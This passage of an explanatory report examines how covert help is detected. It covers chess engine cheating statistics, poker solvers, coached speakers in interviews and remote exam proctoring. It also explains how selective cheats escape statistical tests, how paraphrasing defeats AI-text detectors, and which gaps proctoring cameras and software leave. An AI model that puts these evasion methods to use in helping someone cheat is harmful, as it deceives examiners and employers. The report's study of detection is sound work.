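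Online, the same 100,000 performances would include 2,000 cheats. Even at a z-score of 4.25, the test would flag about 1,000 cheats for each honest player, again assuming that it catches half. FIDE also arrives at odds of about 1,000 to 1 for its online threshold. The same z-score can therefore be near-certain evidence of cheating in one setting and doubtful evidence in another, depending on how common cheating is.

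These odds assume that honest results follow the bell curve even at the extremes and that the player's rating is accurate. The teenager with the outdated rating shows how the second assumption can fail, which is a good reason to treat 2.50 only as supporting evidence.

### Closures on Chess.com

Chess.com, the largest chess website, closes well over 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules. The January edition of *Fair Play Update* (2026), by the site's Fair Play Team, reports that these closures amounted to 0.52% of active users, up from 0.48% in December. That implies about 29 million active users. Figures for other months come from the March edition of *Fair Play Update* (2026) and two monthly newsletters, *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026).

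| Month in 2026 | Accounts closed | Of which titled players | Fair play reports created |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 152,000 | 11 | over 1.2 million |
| March | 130,000 | 18 | – |
| May | 163,856 | 20 | 1,137,272 |
| June | 148,623 | 18 | 1,043,289 |

Titled players, meaning grandmasters and holders of lower titles, have the most to lose from being caught. Most account closures start with the site's own checks, though *Fair Play Update* attributes thousands a month to user reports. The site looks at several indicators, so the totals don't measure how well move analysis works on its own.

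Chess.com's account closure figures don't measure the base rate of cheating. They leave out cheats the company missed and include any honest players whose accounts it closed by mistake, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of either there are. The monthly rate is also a poor guide to the yearly rate, because one person may open several accounts.

Chess.com has tried to estimate how common cheating is in Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize tournament for titled players. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, by TarjeiJS, reports that Chess.com's team modeled how well each player should do and counted those who did better than expected. Some honest players will always do better by chance, but a larger number than chance would produce suggests cheating. From this surplus, the team estimated that in almost every event between March 2023 and March 2024, fewer than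 2% of players cheated. Over the same year, it closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants for cheating in the tournament.

The article also gives closure rates for players who did and did not overperform, from which the numbers of people follow.

| Group | Players | Share closed | Number closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overperformed at least once | 674 | 3.6% | about 24 |
| Never overperformed | 3,666 | 0.7% | about 26 |

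About half of the roughly 50 players whose accounts were closed for cheating had never done better than the model predicted, so an organiser who investigated only surprising results would have missed them. Surprising results are still worth checking, because overperformers were five times as likely as other players to have their accounts closed. But about 650 of the 674 overperformers' accounts were never closed. If the closures are taken as correct, overperformance as a test for cheating had a detection rate of about 49% and a false positive rate of about 15%.

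The real detection rate may be even lower, because the closures include only the cheats whom Chess.com caught. Players who cheat rarely and win only slightly more often are less likely to overperform or to be caught in some other way. Unless the model corrects for cheats who never overperform, their true share could also be higher than the estimated 2%, because these players add nothing to the surplus on which the estimate rests. The estimate is also out of date for this tournament, because Chess.com made monitoring software compulsory in prize events in September 2025, and *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* reports significantly less engine use since then.

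The opposite mistake is to treat a good result as proof of cheating, and it has already harmed a famous player. In November 2023, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz games, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that the streak was too unlikely to be honest. Turk and Polson recount that Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A separate statistical analysis put the probability that he was honest at about 99.6%. Nakamura plays so many games, many of them against much weaker opponents, that he was likely to have a very long streak at some point.

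### Why a few hints escape

Regan's method works best against someone who copies the engine often, and is unlikely to catch someone who cheats selectively. Suppose the player in the 200-move example takes one hint per game, always in a difficult position where the chance of finding the engine's move unaided is 25%. Each hint then adds 0.75 matches on average. Over eight games that makes 6 extra matches, which raises the z-score by only about 1.

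The test would eventually catch the cheat, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of games while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. But the expected z-score would reach 4.25 only after about 150 games and 5 after about 210, and few people play 210 serious tournament games in two years. In Keren's simulation, one well-timed hint per game was worth about 80 to 140 Elo points. The average scaled difference might reveal the cheating sooner than the match count, since a decisive hint also prevents a serious mistake, but one good move per game is a small part of the average.

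A careful cheat could do better still by playing a little worse elsewhere. Compare two players in the 200-move example:

| Kind of position | Matches, honest player | Matches, cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious (40) | 38 | 38 |
| Ordinary (100) | 45 | 15 |
| Difficult (60) | 15 | 45 |
| All (200) | 98 | 98 |

Both have a z-score of exactly 0. Yet the second player finds three quarters of the engine's moves in difficult positions and only 15% in ordinary ones, which no honest player would do. The formula adds up the matches before comparing them with the prediction, so the result doesn't show which positions they came from. Turk and Polson prove that reshuffling a player's good and bad moves among the same positions doesn't change the match rate, the average loss or the z-score.

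### Using the order of the moves

Turk and Polson propose a test that takes the order of the moves into account. It records how difficult each position was and how good the player's move was. Plotting quality against difficulty gives one point per move, and joining the points in order represents the game as a line.

Honest players make worse moves when positions get harder. On the chart, quality falls as difficulty rises and recovers as it drops, so the line goes back and forth along roughly the same path. Turk and Polson assume that a cheat consults the engine when a position becomes difficult and that an excellent move follows. In that case quality rises shortly after difficulty does, and the line tends to run in loops that all turn the same way. The size and direction of the loops can be measured with a quantity called the Lévy area:

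A = ½ Σ qₜ(cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₊₁)

Here *q* is the quality of move *t*, and *c* is the difficulty of the position before or after it. If one hard position is surrounded by easy ones, a good move just after it raises *A* and a good move just before it lowers *A*. For honest players, these effects should roughly cancel out.

One game is too short to provide much evidence, so the test combines evidence across games. Turk and Polson describe this as a bet against the player's honesty that starts with a stake of 1. After each game, the stake changes according to the share of honest games that would look at least as unusual. If that share is half, the stake shrinks to 0.64 of its previous size, and if it is 1 in 100, the stake grows by a factor of about 4.5. The test flags the player once the stake reaches 100. In one simulated match this happened at game 10, mostly because two very unusual games each multiplied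 the stake by almost 18.

The bet lets the organiser check the result after every game. With an ordinary test, repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. With the bet, the probability that an honest player is ever flagged stays below 1%, however many games follow, provided that the model of honest play is right.

To try out the test, Turk and Polson simulated matches of up to 60 games of 40 moves each. They ran 400 matches at each strength of assistance, from 0 (none) to 1 (full dependence on the engine).

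| Strength of assistance | Share of cheats flagged within 60 games |
|---|---|
| None (honest) | 0% |
| Subtle (0.15) | 0.8% |
| Mild (0.30) | 2.5% |
| Moderate (0.50) | 46% |
| Blatant (0.70) | 98% |

Half of the blatant cheats who were caught had been flagged by game 14. In a second simulation, of a 40-game match, the cheat used engine moves only in the hardest positions of each game. The test had essentially no chance of catching the cheat with 5 assisted moves out of 40. It caught the cheat 15% of the time with 8, 79% of the time with 12, and every time with 20. The one or two hints per game that Keren found so valuable are far too few for this test to detect.

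The new order-based test barely detects a cheat who gets a little help on every move, because such help raises the general level of play without changing the pattern of stronger and weaker moves. In the simulation, a detector based on totals separated these cheats from honest players perfectly. But it did no better than guessing against cheats who had only rearranged their good moves, whom the order-based test detected very well. Turk and Polson therefore recommend combining the two tests, which worked well against both kinds of cheat.

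All of these results come from sequences of numbers that a computer generated for difficulty and quality, not from games played by humans or analysed by an engine. The simulation was programmed to make cheats differ from honest players in the same pattern that the test looks for. When Turk and Polson refer to play at the level of Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, they mean simulated numbers with a similar average accuracy.

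The timing of the help is a particular concern because in the main simulation the good move comes one turn after the difficult position, whereas a real cheat would ask the engine about the position on the board and play its answer at once. The formula above gives a good move in an isolated hard position zero weight if the positions on either side are equally easy. The full test's five other measures of the same type might still detect such a move, but only real games with known cheating could show whether they do. The 98% is best read as what the test could achieve if cheats behaved as the simulation assumes.

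### What the method needs

Statistical detection of this kind depends on four conditions. There must be a reference for the best choice that is close to what a hidden helper would recommend. The organiser must know how strong the person is, to have a baseline for judging the performance. The person must make many comparable decisions, or luck will hide the effect of the help. Finally, there must be a full record of those decisions and the situations in which the person made them.

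Chess meets all four unusually well. Other activities meet only some of them.

| Condition | Online poker | Job interview | Negotiation | Board meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference for the best choice | Partly | For some technical questions | Rarely | No |
| Known strength | Partly | No | No | No |
| Many comparable decisions | Yes | No | Only in routine deals | No |
| Full record | Yes, held by the site | Often, if remote | Sometimes | Rarely |

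Turk and Polson suggest also using their test for exams, trading desks and computer games, but they don't list conversation. All three suggested uses produce long series of decisions that someone can score.

### Online poker

Online poker is the closest parallel to chess. Large sites such as PokerStars and GGPoker ban real-time assistance, which includes consulting a solver during a hand. A solver is a program that calculates a strategy opponents cannot exploit. Players may study with one between sessions, much as chess players prepare with engines at home.

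The site records every hand in full, including cards that players never showed each other. A regular who sits at several tables at once can also play hundreds of hands an hour, so the third condition is easier to meet than in chess.

Poker has a less clear reference for comparison than chess. In many situations a solver recommends a mixture, such as betting 30% of the time and checking 70%, because a predictable player is easy to beat. A single bet therefore can't show whether a player followed the solver, and the site has to compare frequencies over many similar hands. Suppose regular players bet half the time in a situation where the solver bets 30% of the time. After 100 such hands, someone who followed the solver would have bet about 30 times instead of 50, which is four standard deviations below the average. The recommendation also depends on the solver's assumptions about the opponents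 and the possible bet sizes, and its balanced strategy is often not the most profitable one against weak players.

Poker has no official equivalent of the Elo rating. Winnings are a poor substitute, because luck dominates them for thousands of hands. A site can instead check a player's history for a sudden change in style, but a player who has memorised solver strategies will show the same change without any help at the table. Memorisation makes detection less difficult in chess, because a player who has memorised openings will soon reach a position nobody has seen before.

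Selective use is also hard to detect in poker. A player who consults a solver only for the few largest pots in a session leaves very little data, and the advice is worth most in those hands.

### Interviews, negotiations and board meetings

Only some interview questions have a reference answer. A programming problem may have a known best solution, though often there are several good ones and many candidates will have practised it. A question like "Tell me about a time you disagreed with your manager" has no such solution. An employer could put it to a language model and compare the model's answer with the candidate's, but the model would answer differently each time, and a candidate who used one would reword its answer anyway. Chess engines may also disagree with each other, but a player who takes a move from an engine has to play that exact move.

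The second condition is harder to meet because employers hold interviews to find out how good a candidate is, and they usually lack a reliable rating beforehand. When someone with a modest CV performs surprisingly well, they may have been coached, or they may be better than their CV suggests. Results from an earlier round can serve as a rough guide, but the rounds usually test different things.

Even with perfect references and ratings, an interview would be too short for this method. If a candidate has a 50% chance of giving the best answer to each of *n* questions, getting every one right gives the highest possible z-score, √n. Ten perfect answers give 3.2, and it would take about 25 to reach the level that FIDE requires over the board. The bell curve is unreliable for such small numbers, but an exact calculation also shows that ten answers are too few, since one honest candidate in 1,024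 would get them all right. In the Swiss study of applicants for a research job, each candidate had only four situations to describe, which would limit the z-score to 2 under the same assumption.

The method is better suited to recruitment tests with dozens of multiple-choice questions. These tests have correct answers and a full record, and earlier candidates' results show how difficult each question is, so the only missing information is the candidate's true level.

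In a negotiation, the best offer depends on what the other side would accept, which the other side keeps to itself. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the best possible result in their trading game only because they had set each chip's value to each player. Real negotiators may never find out whether they could have got more. A large negotiation also has a few important moves and a lot of talk, and there may be no organiser entitled to a recording.

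Routine deals, such as freight rates agreed by phone, come closer to the conditions that make detection work in chess. A company that records its calls may have thousands of similar negotiations on file, along with the market price for each route. It could notice that an employee had suddenly become much better at negotiating, though it couldn't tell whether the reason was AI, experience or a weaker market. But the person being deceived works for another company and has heard only a few of those calls.

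Board meetings lack nearly all the conditions that make it possible to catch chess cheats from their moves. A director may speak ten times in an afternoon on ten different subjects. Minutes normally record what the board decided and the main reasons, not who said what, word for word. The board may not learn for years, if ever, whether a director was right to oppose an acquisition. Directors also bring briefing papers written by others, so it is normal for them to make remarks well beyond their own expertise.

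## Whether a coached speaker can be recognised

Most conversations contain too few comparable decisions for the statistical methods used to catch chess cheats, so the other party has to judge by what they hear and see. The best evidence of how much people notice comes from experiments in which someone secretly spoke words supplied by another person or a chatbot.

### Listeners with no reason to suspect

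Stanley Milgram called a person who speaks someone else's words in real time a "cyranoid", after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac tells a tongue-tied nobleman how to woo a woman. In *Developing the cyranoid method*, Corti describes two small studies Milgram ran in the early 1980s. In one, 20 adults each talked about personal and political matters with one of four people who repeated Milgram's words. Afterwards, none of the 20 agreed that their partner had merely repeated messages received by radio. Milgram had no comparison group, and he never systematically analysed most of his data.

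In the other study, panels of up to six high school teachers interviewed two boys aged 11 and 12. One boy answered for himself and the other repeated Milgram's answers, and the boys swapped roles between panels. Milgram then told the teachers that the interviews had a very unusual feature and asked what it was. None of them came close to guessing it, although one had seen an earpiece and thought the boy might have a hearing disability.

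Corti and Alex Gillespie repeated both studies with comparison groups and reported the results in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*. In the first, 40 adults each chatted for ten minutes with a man who either spoke for himself or repeated the words of a woman in another room. In the second, 72 people, in panels of three to five, questioned either a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor for 20 minutes about science, literature and politics. The boy and the professor each spoke for themselves with some panels and repeated the other's words with the rest.

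| What listeners believed about the speaker | Speaker repeating another's words | Speaker using his own words |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated radio messages (chats) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gave scripted responses (chats) | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Did not speak his own thoughts (chats) | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Repeated radio messages (panels) | 2 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

In the panel interviews, the detection rate and the false positive rate were both 2 in 36, or about 6%, so a listener's suspicion was no evidence that a speaker was being coached. The groups were small, though, and the true detection rate could have been almost one in five.

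The set-up made the help harder to detect in some ways, because the speakers had practised, the listeners had no reason to be wary, and a human helper can reply without the delay of an AI. But these speakers took every word from someone else, so they had much more to hide than a person who takes an occasional hint.

Professional interviewers were no more observant in the trial that Mroczka describes, which Business Today (2024) reported in February. After each of the 32 usable interviews, the interviewer filled in a survey with several chances to raise concerns about the candidate. None mentioned cheating, and 72% were confident in their hiring decision. One was so impressed that they suggested recruiting the candidate as an interviewer. When candidates did badly because they didn't understand ChatGPT's answer, interviewers blamed a lack of practice.

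If interviewers had a 9% chance of voicing a suspicion each time, a run of 32 without one would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate was probably lower. Some may have had doubts they didn't write down. The interviewers also had only sound to judge by, and few people at the time expected this kind of cheating.

### Listeners who expect a trick

Many interviewers in 2026 know about the tools and watch for them. Two of the chatbot experiments by Corti and Gillespie suggest opposite conclusions about the effect of a warning.

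In one experiment, 20 judges typed questions to two women sitting side by side. The judges knew that one woman was speaking a chatbot's replies and the other a person's, and 18 of the 20 correctly identified which was which. In the other, 28 people each talked with a woman and had to decide whether she was speaking a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. She was always speaking the chatbot's words, but 22 of the 28 thought she was pretending. When the replies appeared as text on a screen instead, only 11 of 30 people made that mistake.

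The judges who did well had an honest speaker for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was honest. An interviewer can compare candidates but doesn't know how many of them, if any, are coached. The judges also had a much easier task than an interviewer today because the chatbots they faced in 2015 were incoherent. The 22 people who were mistaken suggest that when an innocent explanation is available, people prefer to believe that the person in front of them is speaking their own words.

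People are poor at recognising deception. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of about 200 research reports and found that people judged 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements. Covert coaching may be even harder to spot, because a coached answer can be true and the speaker hides only its source.

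Suspicion is nevertheless common. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, published a survey of 63 interviewers, 52 of whom worked at large technology companies. Of those 52, 81% had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat, but only 31% had definitely caught one. The survey doesn't show how often those suspicions were correct.

### What the words reveal

Programs that detect AI-written text often measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Speech gives these programs little evidence, because a one-minute answer contains only about 150 words and a coached person usually rewords the advice and adds their own hesitations.

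Rewording alone can defeat a detector of AI-generated text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, rewrote model-written passages with a paraphrasing program. DetectGPT, a well-known detector that they set to wrongly flag 1% of human text, detected 70% of the original passages but only 5% of the paraphrased ones. Detectors and language models have both changed since then, but a person who puts advice into their own words still removes much of what a detector measures.

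Detectors can also be unfair to people writing in a second language. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrases. The same habits would affect a transcript of their speech.

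Even a perfect detector could not prove live coaching. A candidate who rehearsed with a chatbot beforehand may repeat the same words from memory.

A sudden change of style is a better sign of coaching than formal language, because the listener can compare it with the speaker's own usual speech. Someone who chats loosely about the weather and then answers a technical question in polished paragraphs may be reading. But they may also have rehearsed the answer or know the subject well, since most people speak more precisely about their own work than about other things.

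A counterpart who is meeting someone for the first time has little to compare that person's answers with. When the professor in the panel study spoke through the boy, his average turn fell from 72 words to 17, and independent raters scored the sophistication of his answers at 2.7 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Someone who knew the professor might have noticed the difference, but the panels had never met him. The cause of the change is unclear. The professor may have had to be brief so that the boy could repeat his words, or he may have adapted to being treated as a child. The boy's answers were about as short when the professor spoke them as when the boy spoke them himself.

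Board members are better able to recognise when a colleague is being coached, since they may have heard each other speak for years, but briefing papers can also explain sudden expertise.

### Pauses, gaze and reading aloud

A coached person who waits for an AI will pause before answering. Listeners notice that something is odd, but they don't necessarily think of a machine. In the conversations that Corti and Gillespie timed, the woman speaking the chatbot's words took 4 to 6 seconds to reply on average. The 20 people who had expected an ordinary chat with a stranger guessed afterwards what the study was about:

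| Guess | People |
|---|---|
| How people handle strange or unexpected situations | 7 |
| How people talk to someone shy or introverted | 4 |
| How people talk to someone with a disability such as autism or a speech impairment | 3 |
| How people interact with a computer or robot | 2 |
| How strangers talk to each other | 1 |
| Something else | 3 |

Seven of the 20 associated the machine's effects with shyness or disability. In 2026, an interviewer who has read about AI cheating could easily make the opposite mistake and take a shy or disabled candidate for a coached one.

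A long pause after a hard question is weak evidence of coaching. The honest applicants whom Brosy and colleagues timed took about as long to answer as a candidate waiting for an AI, so no cut-off could separate the two groups.

Comparing pauses after easy and hard questions would flag some honest people and miss some coached ones. An honest speaker usually names their home town at once but pauses before describing a difficult project, while someone who waits for the software every time pauses before both. However, a person who uses an interpreter or translates each question in their head also pauses before both. A coached person who answers the easy questions without the software shows the same pattern as an honest speaker.

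Gaze is ambiguous for similar reasons. People often look away from a face while they work out an answer. On a video call they may also be looking at their notes, a second screen or the other person's picture, which is not where the camera is. Software can use an ordinary webcam to estimate where someone is looking, but the estimate is typically wrong by several degrees. At 60 centimetres from the screen, an error of four degrees moves the estimate by about 4 centimetres, which could be enough to confuse a window of text with the face next to it.

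Regular left-to-right eye movements would be stronger evidence that someone is reading, but they would not show whether the text came from an AI or from the person's own notes. Advice through an earpiece does not produce these eye movements.

Reading aloud also sounds different from ordinary talk. Readers make fewer false starts, say "um" less often and pause mainly at the ends of phrases, whereas people composing their sentences also pause mid-phrase. Chris Morrow, the Manchester recruiter, described this impression when he compared coached candidates to people reading from an autocue. But these signs can only reveal someone who reads out a full answer. Speakers who get only two- or three-word hints, such as those from the in-ear assistant of Chen and colleagues, still have to compose the sentence, so they hesitate as usual.

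Each of these signs has several innocent causes.

| Sign | Why a coached person may show it | Why an honest person may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses | Waiting for the advice | Thinking, nervousness, a stammer, a second language, an interpreter |
| Eyes away from the camera | Reading advice on a screen | Thinking, notes, shyness, autism, poor eyesight |
| Formal or even speech | Repeating a written answer | Rehearsal, a language learned from textbooks, autism |
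| Stock phrases such as "That's a good question" | Filling the wait | Nervousness, politeness, interview training |
| Something in the ear | Hearing the advice | A hearing aid, headphones for the call, an interpreter's voice |

Several signs together may not be much stronger evidence than one, because they often have the same cause. A nervous candidate speaking a second language may pause, look away and use formal stock phrases. Tech Times UK also warns that Morrow's signs are not proof.

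### Follow-up questions

A counterpart who is unsure whether a speaker is being coached can ask why they chose one solution over another, change one of the conditions, or ask for an example. One of the interviewers in Mroczka's trial normally adds "1-2 unique twists" to a stock problem to find out whether a fast candidate is good or has seen the problem before.

Many interviews lack this step. PentesterLab (2026), which trains people to test computer systems for security weaknesses, argues that most interview formats test only the output. Even candidates asked to explain how a well-known type of attack works are rewarded for the right final answer, which they can get from a model.

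Follow-up questions test whether someone understands an answer, which is not the same as whether they had help with it.

| | Understands the answer | Does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Coached | Can explain it | Struggles, unless the software also supplies the explanation |
| Not coached | Can explain it | Struggles |

An experienced engineer who uses an AI to save time will pass, while an honest beginner who memorised a solution or an honest expert who panics will fail. This may be good enough for an employer who mainly wants to know whether the candidate understands the work, but not for an exam or a chess tournament, where the rules forbid help even to people who could explain every answer.

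In court, a witness may understand a coached answer and still not remember what happened, so a cross-examiner has to ask about details that other evidence can confirm. A negotiator has less to gain from asking the other side to explain an offer, because people often keep their reasons to themselves. In a boardroom, a director who gives good reasons for a vote may have taken them from an AI model.

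Follow-up questions still expose some coached people, but they help little if the interviewer misreads the answer. In the interviewing.io trial, one candidate could not justify ChatGPT's statement about running time, and the interviewer was confused but did not suspect cheating.

Changing the task helps only if the change is substantial. Candidates in the trial coped with lightly modified questions, though they said ChatGPT needed more prompting. Some questions that looked new were old problems with a different story. In Mroczka's example, a girl must find two numbered birthday cards that add up to 18. This is a famous practice problem about finding two numbers with a given sum, and ChatGPT does well on such questions. Only questions with new inputs and outputs clearly reduced the pass rate, and current models are much better at those too.

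Coaching software can process a follow-up like any other question, and it usually has a transcript of everything said before. Faster models also shorten the delay before each answer. Suppose an interviewer asks ten quick questions about a project, each of which an honest candidate would answer almost immediately. If a coached candidate can start each answer only after 3.5 seconds, the ten answers contain about 33 seconds of extra silence. If the software produces its first words after 0.8 seconds and the candidate needs another half a second to read them, the extra silence falls to about 11 seconds.

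In the panel interviews, the panels could ask the boy anything they liked about three broad subjects for 20 minutes, including follow-ups, while a professor supplied his answers. Nobody openly questioned whether the boy was speaking for himself. Questioning may therefore do little to expose someone coached by an AI that answers as quickly and sensibly as the professor did.

People may also fail to ask the most revealing questions. Milgram had hoped to discuss Freud and Darwin through the boys, but found that some teachers "stuck to fractions and parts of speech". In the repeat study, independent raters scored the difficulty of the panels' main questions from 1 to 5. The average was 2.0 when the boy spoke for himself, 2.6 when he spoke for the professor and 2.9 when the professor spoke for himself. The panels adjusted to what they heard, but still asked a child easier questions. The sophistication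 of one answer had no measurable effect on the difficulty of the next main question, although a harder question would be most useful after an unexpectedly good answer.

Questions about personal experience are likely to work for longer, because the software doesn't know what the speaker did. A counterpart could ask who else worked on a project, what went wrong in the second month and who decided to change the plan. A model can invent answers, so the counterpart also needs a way to check them, such as calling a former colleague. If an answer proved false, the counterpart would know that the speaker had lied about the project, but not whether the speaker or the software had made up the lie.

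### Honest people taken for machines

Employers already reject people on impressions of this kind. In one survey, 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI, though this figure is about written applications. It almost certainly comes from the hiring-software company Greenhouse's 2026 survey of employers, because the headline of Cawley's November 2026 article quotes Ophir Samson, Greenhouse's head of voice AI.

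Employment Practices Solutions surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia (*Is That Applicant Real?*, 2026). Of the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland, 89% believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, 2026).

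That description covers two different mistakes. An employer may have thought the applicant didn't exist, or may have known the applicant was real but disliked an application that seemed to come from a chatbot. Neither mistake is about how someone spoke in an interview, so the survey doesn't show how often interviewers wrongly accuse people of covert live coaching.

The respondents were also guessing about their own mistakes, because an employer who rejects an application as fake rarely finds out whether a real person sent it. The 89% shows that employers doubt their own judgement, but it may not be an accurate count of those who have made the mistake.

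Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the answer, because it promotes AI interviews. Its chief executive, Daniel Chait, argues that employers should offer one to every applicant, since only 5 in 100 applications now lead to an interview. Employers more often turn to human interviewers. In Britain and Ireland, 90% said they had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those, or about 44% of all employers surveyed there, had added another human interview.

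An extra interview lets a genuine candidate with a suspicious-looking application show that they are real. But the employer may also misjudge the candidate's pauses, gaze or formal speech. The risk is greatest for candidates who naturally show those signs, including many who are disabled or speaking a second language.

An interviewer who suspects coaching can easily ask a further question or offer more time, and either may clear the matter up. Morrow told Tech Times UK that his agency tends to end the interview when it detects unauthorised AI help. If the agency is wrong, the candidate has no chance to explain, and the agency is unlikely to discover its mistake.

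## Monitoring the computer and the room

Listeners rarely recognise a coached speaker, so organisers also look for the device that delivers the advice. Exam bodies have the most experience with this from proctoring, which means supervising test-takers, in person or remotely, to prevent or catch cheating. Remote proctoring spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, when universities and professional bodies could not hold exams in person.

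### What each layer of remote proctoring can see

Remote proctoring usually combines several safeguards. A locked browser shows the test in full screen and blocks other tabs and programs. Other software checks the computer for running programs that could help the test-taker cheat. A webcam and microphone record the test-taker, and an algorithm, a human proctor or both check for suspicious behaviour. Before the test begins, the test-taker may also have to pan the camera around the room.

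| Layer | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked browser | Attempts to open other pages or programs | Anything on another device |
| List of running programs | Known coaching software on the same computer | Unfamiliar programs and other devices |
| Room scan | People and objects in view before the start | Anything that changes afterwards |
| Front webcam | Head and shoulders, a second face, an empty chair | The desk, the hands and the space behind the screen |
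| Microphone | Speech and noise in the room | Text, and sound inside an earpiece |
| Second camera at the side | Head, torso, arms and desk | Anything outside its view |
| Live human proctor | Odd behaviour that no algorithm is set to detect | Whatever the cameras miss, and more as attention fades |

The first two layers rely on software, which can only inspect the computer it runs on. A phone on the desk has its own microphone, processor and internet connection, so it can pick up a question and display an answer without anything passing through the monitored computer. Better software on that computer doesn't help, so detection depends on the cameras, the microphone and whoever is paying attention to them.

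Stapleton and Blanchard (2022), in *Work In Progress*, placed an ordinary webcam at the side of the desk to show the test-taker's hands and keyboard. The students they surveyed in four computer science courses generally preferred the usual front camera, mostly because it needed no setup. One student had to rearrange furniture to fit the second camera. Many who used the side camera thought it would catch more cheating, but the study did not test this. The side view may also be fairer to honest test-takers, since someone who looks down at scratch paper stays in the picture.

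Job interviews are harder to lock down than exams because the candidate needs a video-call program and sometimes a code editor or a browser. Employers often ask candidates to share their screen instead. In the Yangcheng Evening News test, the answer window did not appear on the shared screen.

### Tests with known cheats

To measure how well proctoring works, researchers need to know who really cheated. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues ran a mock exam at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to take it under Proctorio, a program that records the test-taker and gives each recording a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They told six students to cheat by technical means of their own choosing and five to act nervous. The other 19 took the test normally.

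Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, because nobody reached its default threshold of 60 for high suspicion. The two highest scores, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students. The researchers, who knew who had cheated, then adjusted the settings for each cheater individually, but still could not get three of the six to rank in the most suspicious fifth of the group.

Staff who didn't know the students' roles also reviewed the recordings. They caught one of the six cheats and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. They had Proctorio's scores in front of them and watched only the recordings that scored above 30 in full, so their judgement was not independent of the software. They found the work so boring that they all ended up clicking through the highlights. The cameras did not show what students did below chest height, and the room scans were often blurry or left out the desk.

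Six cheats are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Software that catches a third of all cheats would miss six in a row about 9% of the time. The human reviewers caught one of the six, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from below 1% to above 60%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, since a program that wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag none of 24 almost 30% of the time. In an exam with 2,000 honest candidates, the same program would raise 100 false alarms.

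The sample was also unusual. Computer science students know more about computers than most test-takers, and these six could discuss their plans with each other. Nothing was at stake for them, so they may have looked calmer than real cheats. The experiment is good evidence that capable people could get past one widely used product in about 2020, but weak evidence about an average candidate or software sold in 2026. It did not test live AI advice, because products offering it did not exist yet.

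*Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) describes the most recent large test of proctoring, run by Caveon, an exam security firm with a commercial interest in the results. Caveon sent undercover test-takers to more than 100 sittings of American professional exams, both remote and in person. They followed a script of forbidden acts, such as reading notes or photographing questions, and completed more than 90% of them undetected. When proctors noticed something, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue.

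| Undercover test-takers | Share |
|---|---|
| *Remote exams* | |
| Kept printed notes within reach and used them unnoticed | 91% |
| Finished with another person in the room | 60% |
| Left the camera's view without permission and returned unchallenged | 31% |
| *Test centres* | |
| Got notes or other forbidden materials through check-in | 97% |
| Got at least one phone into the exam room | 52% |

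A second person in the room could act as a coach, so the 60% figure is the most relevant to live advice. In the test centres, 85% of those who smuggled in a phone photographed exam questions. Proctors caught only 18% of the people with phones, always after they had taken the pictures.

Caveon markets a monitoring platform as an alternative to relying on proctors. Its customers request these tests, so they may not be typical exam bodies. Its agents knew in advance what they would try and faced no consequences if a proctor caught them. At a conference in 2024, Caveon also presented combined results from its undercover work, so some of the data may be older than the announcement suggests. Because every agent broke the rules, a proctor who accused everyone would have scored 100%, and the tests could not measure how often proctors accuse honest candidates.

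### Catching and deterring

Proctoring can reduce cheating even if it catches almost nobody, as long as people believe it might catch them. Most of the Twente students thought the software would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo. Proctoring also rules out the crudest methods, such as two friends working on the answers side by side, which none of the six cheats tried.

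Dendir and Maxwell's *Cheating in online courses* (2020) measured the effect of webcam recording with a natural experiment. Two American online courses, one in microeconomics and one in geography, began recording exams by webcam in 2018 but otherwise stayed the same. Average scores then fell by 10 to 20%, according to the summary by Bergmans and colleagues. A drop that large suggests that many students had been cheating and that the recording stopped a good share of them.

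Anxiety may explain some of the drop, because people who feel watched can do worse even if they never cheated. The students before and after 2018 were also different people. Bergmans and colleagues describe another study in which unproctored students scored only 3% higher than proctored ones, and its researchers attributed the difference to anxiety.

Most other comparisons show the same pattern as Dendir and Maxwell's, but with smaller effects. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* cites a meta-analysis of 49 studies from 2001 to 2017, in which unsupervised people scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. That would move a median scorer to about the 58th percentile. Bergmans and colleagues summarise an experiment with 295 participants, in which 30% withdrew when they had to take the test under supervision, compared with 19% without it. Some of those who withdrew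 may have planned to cheat, but others may have disliked the camera.

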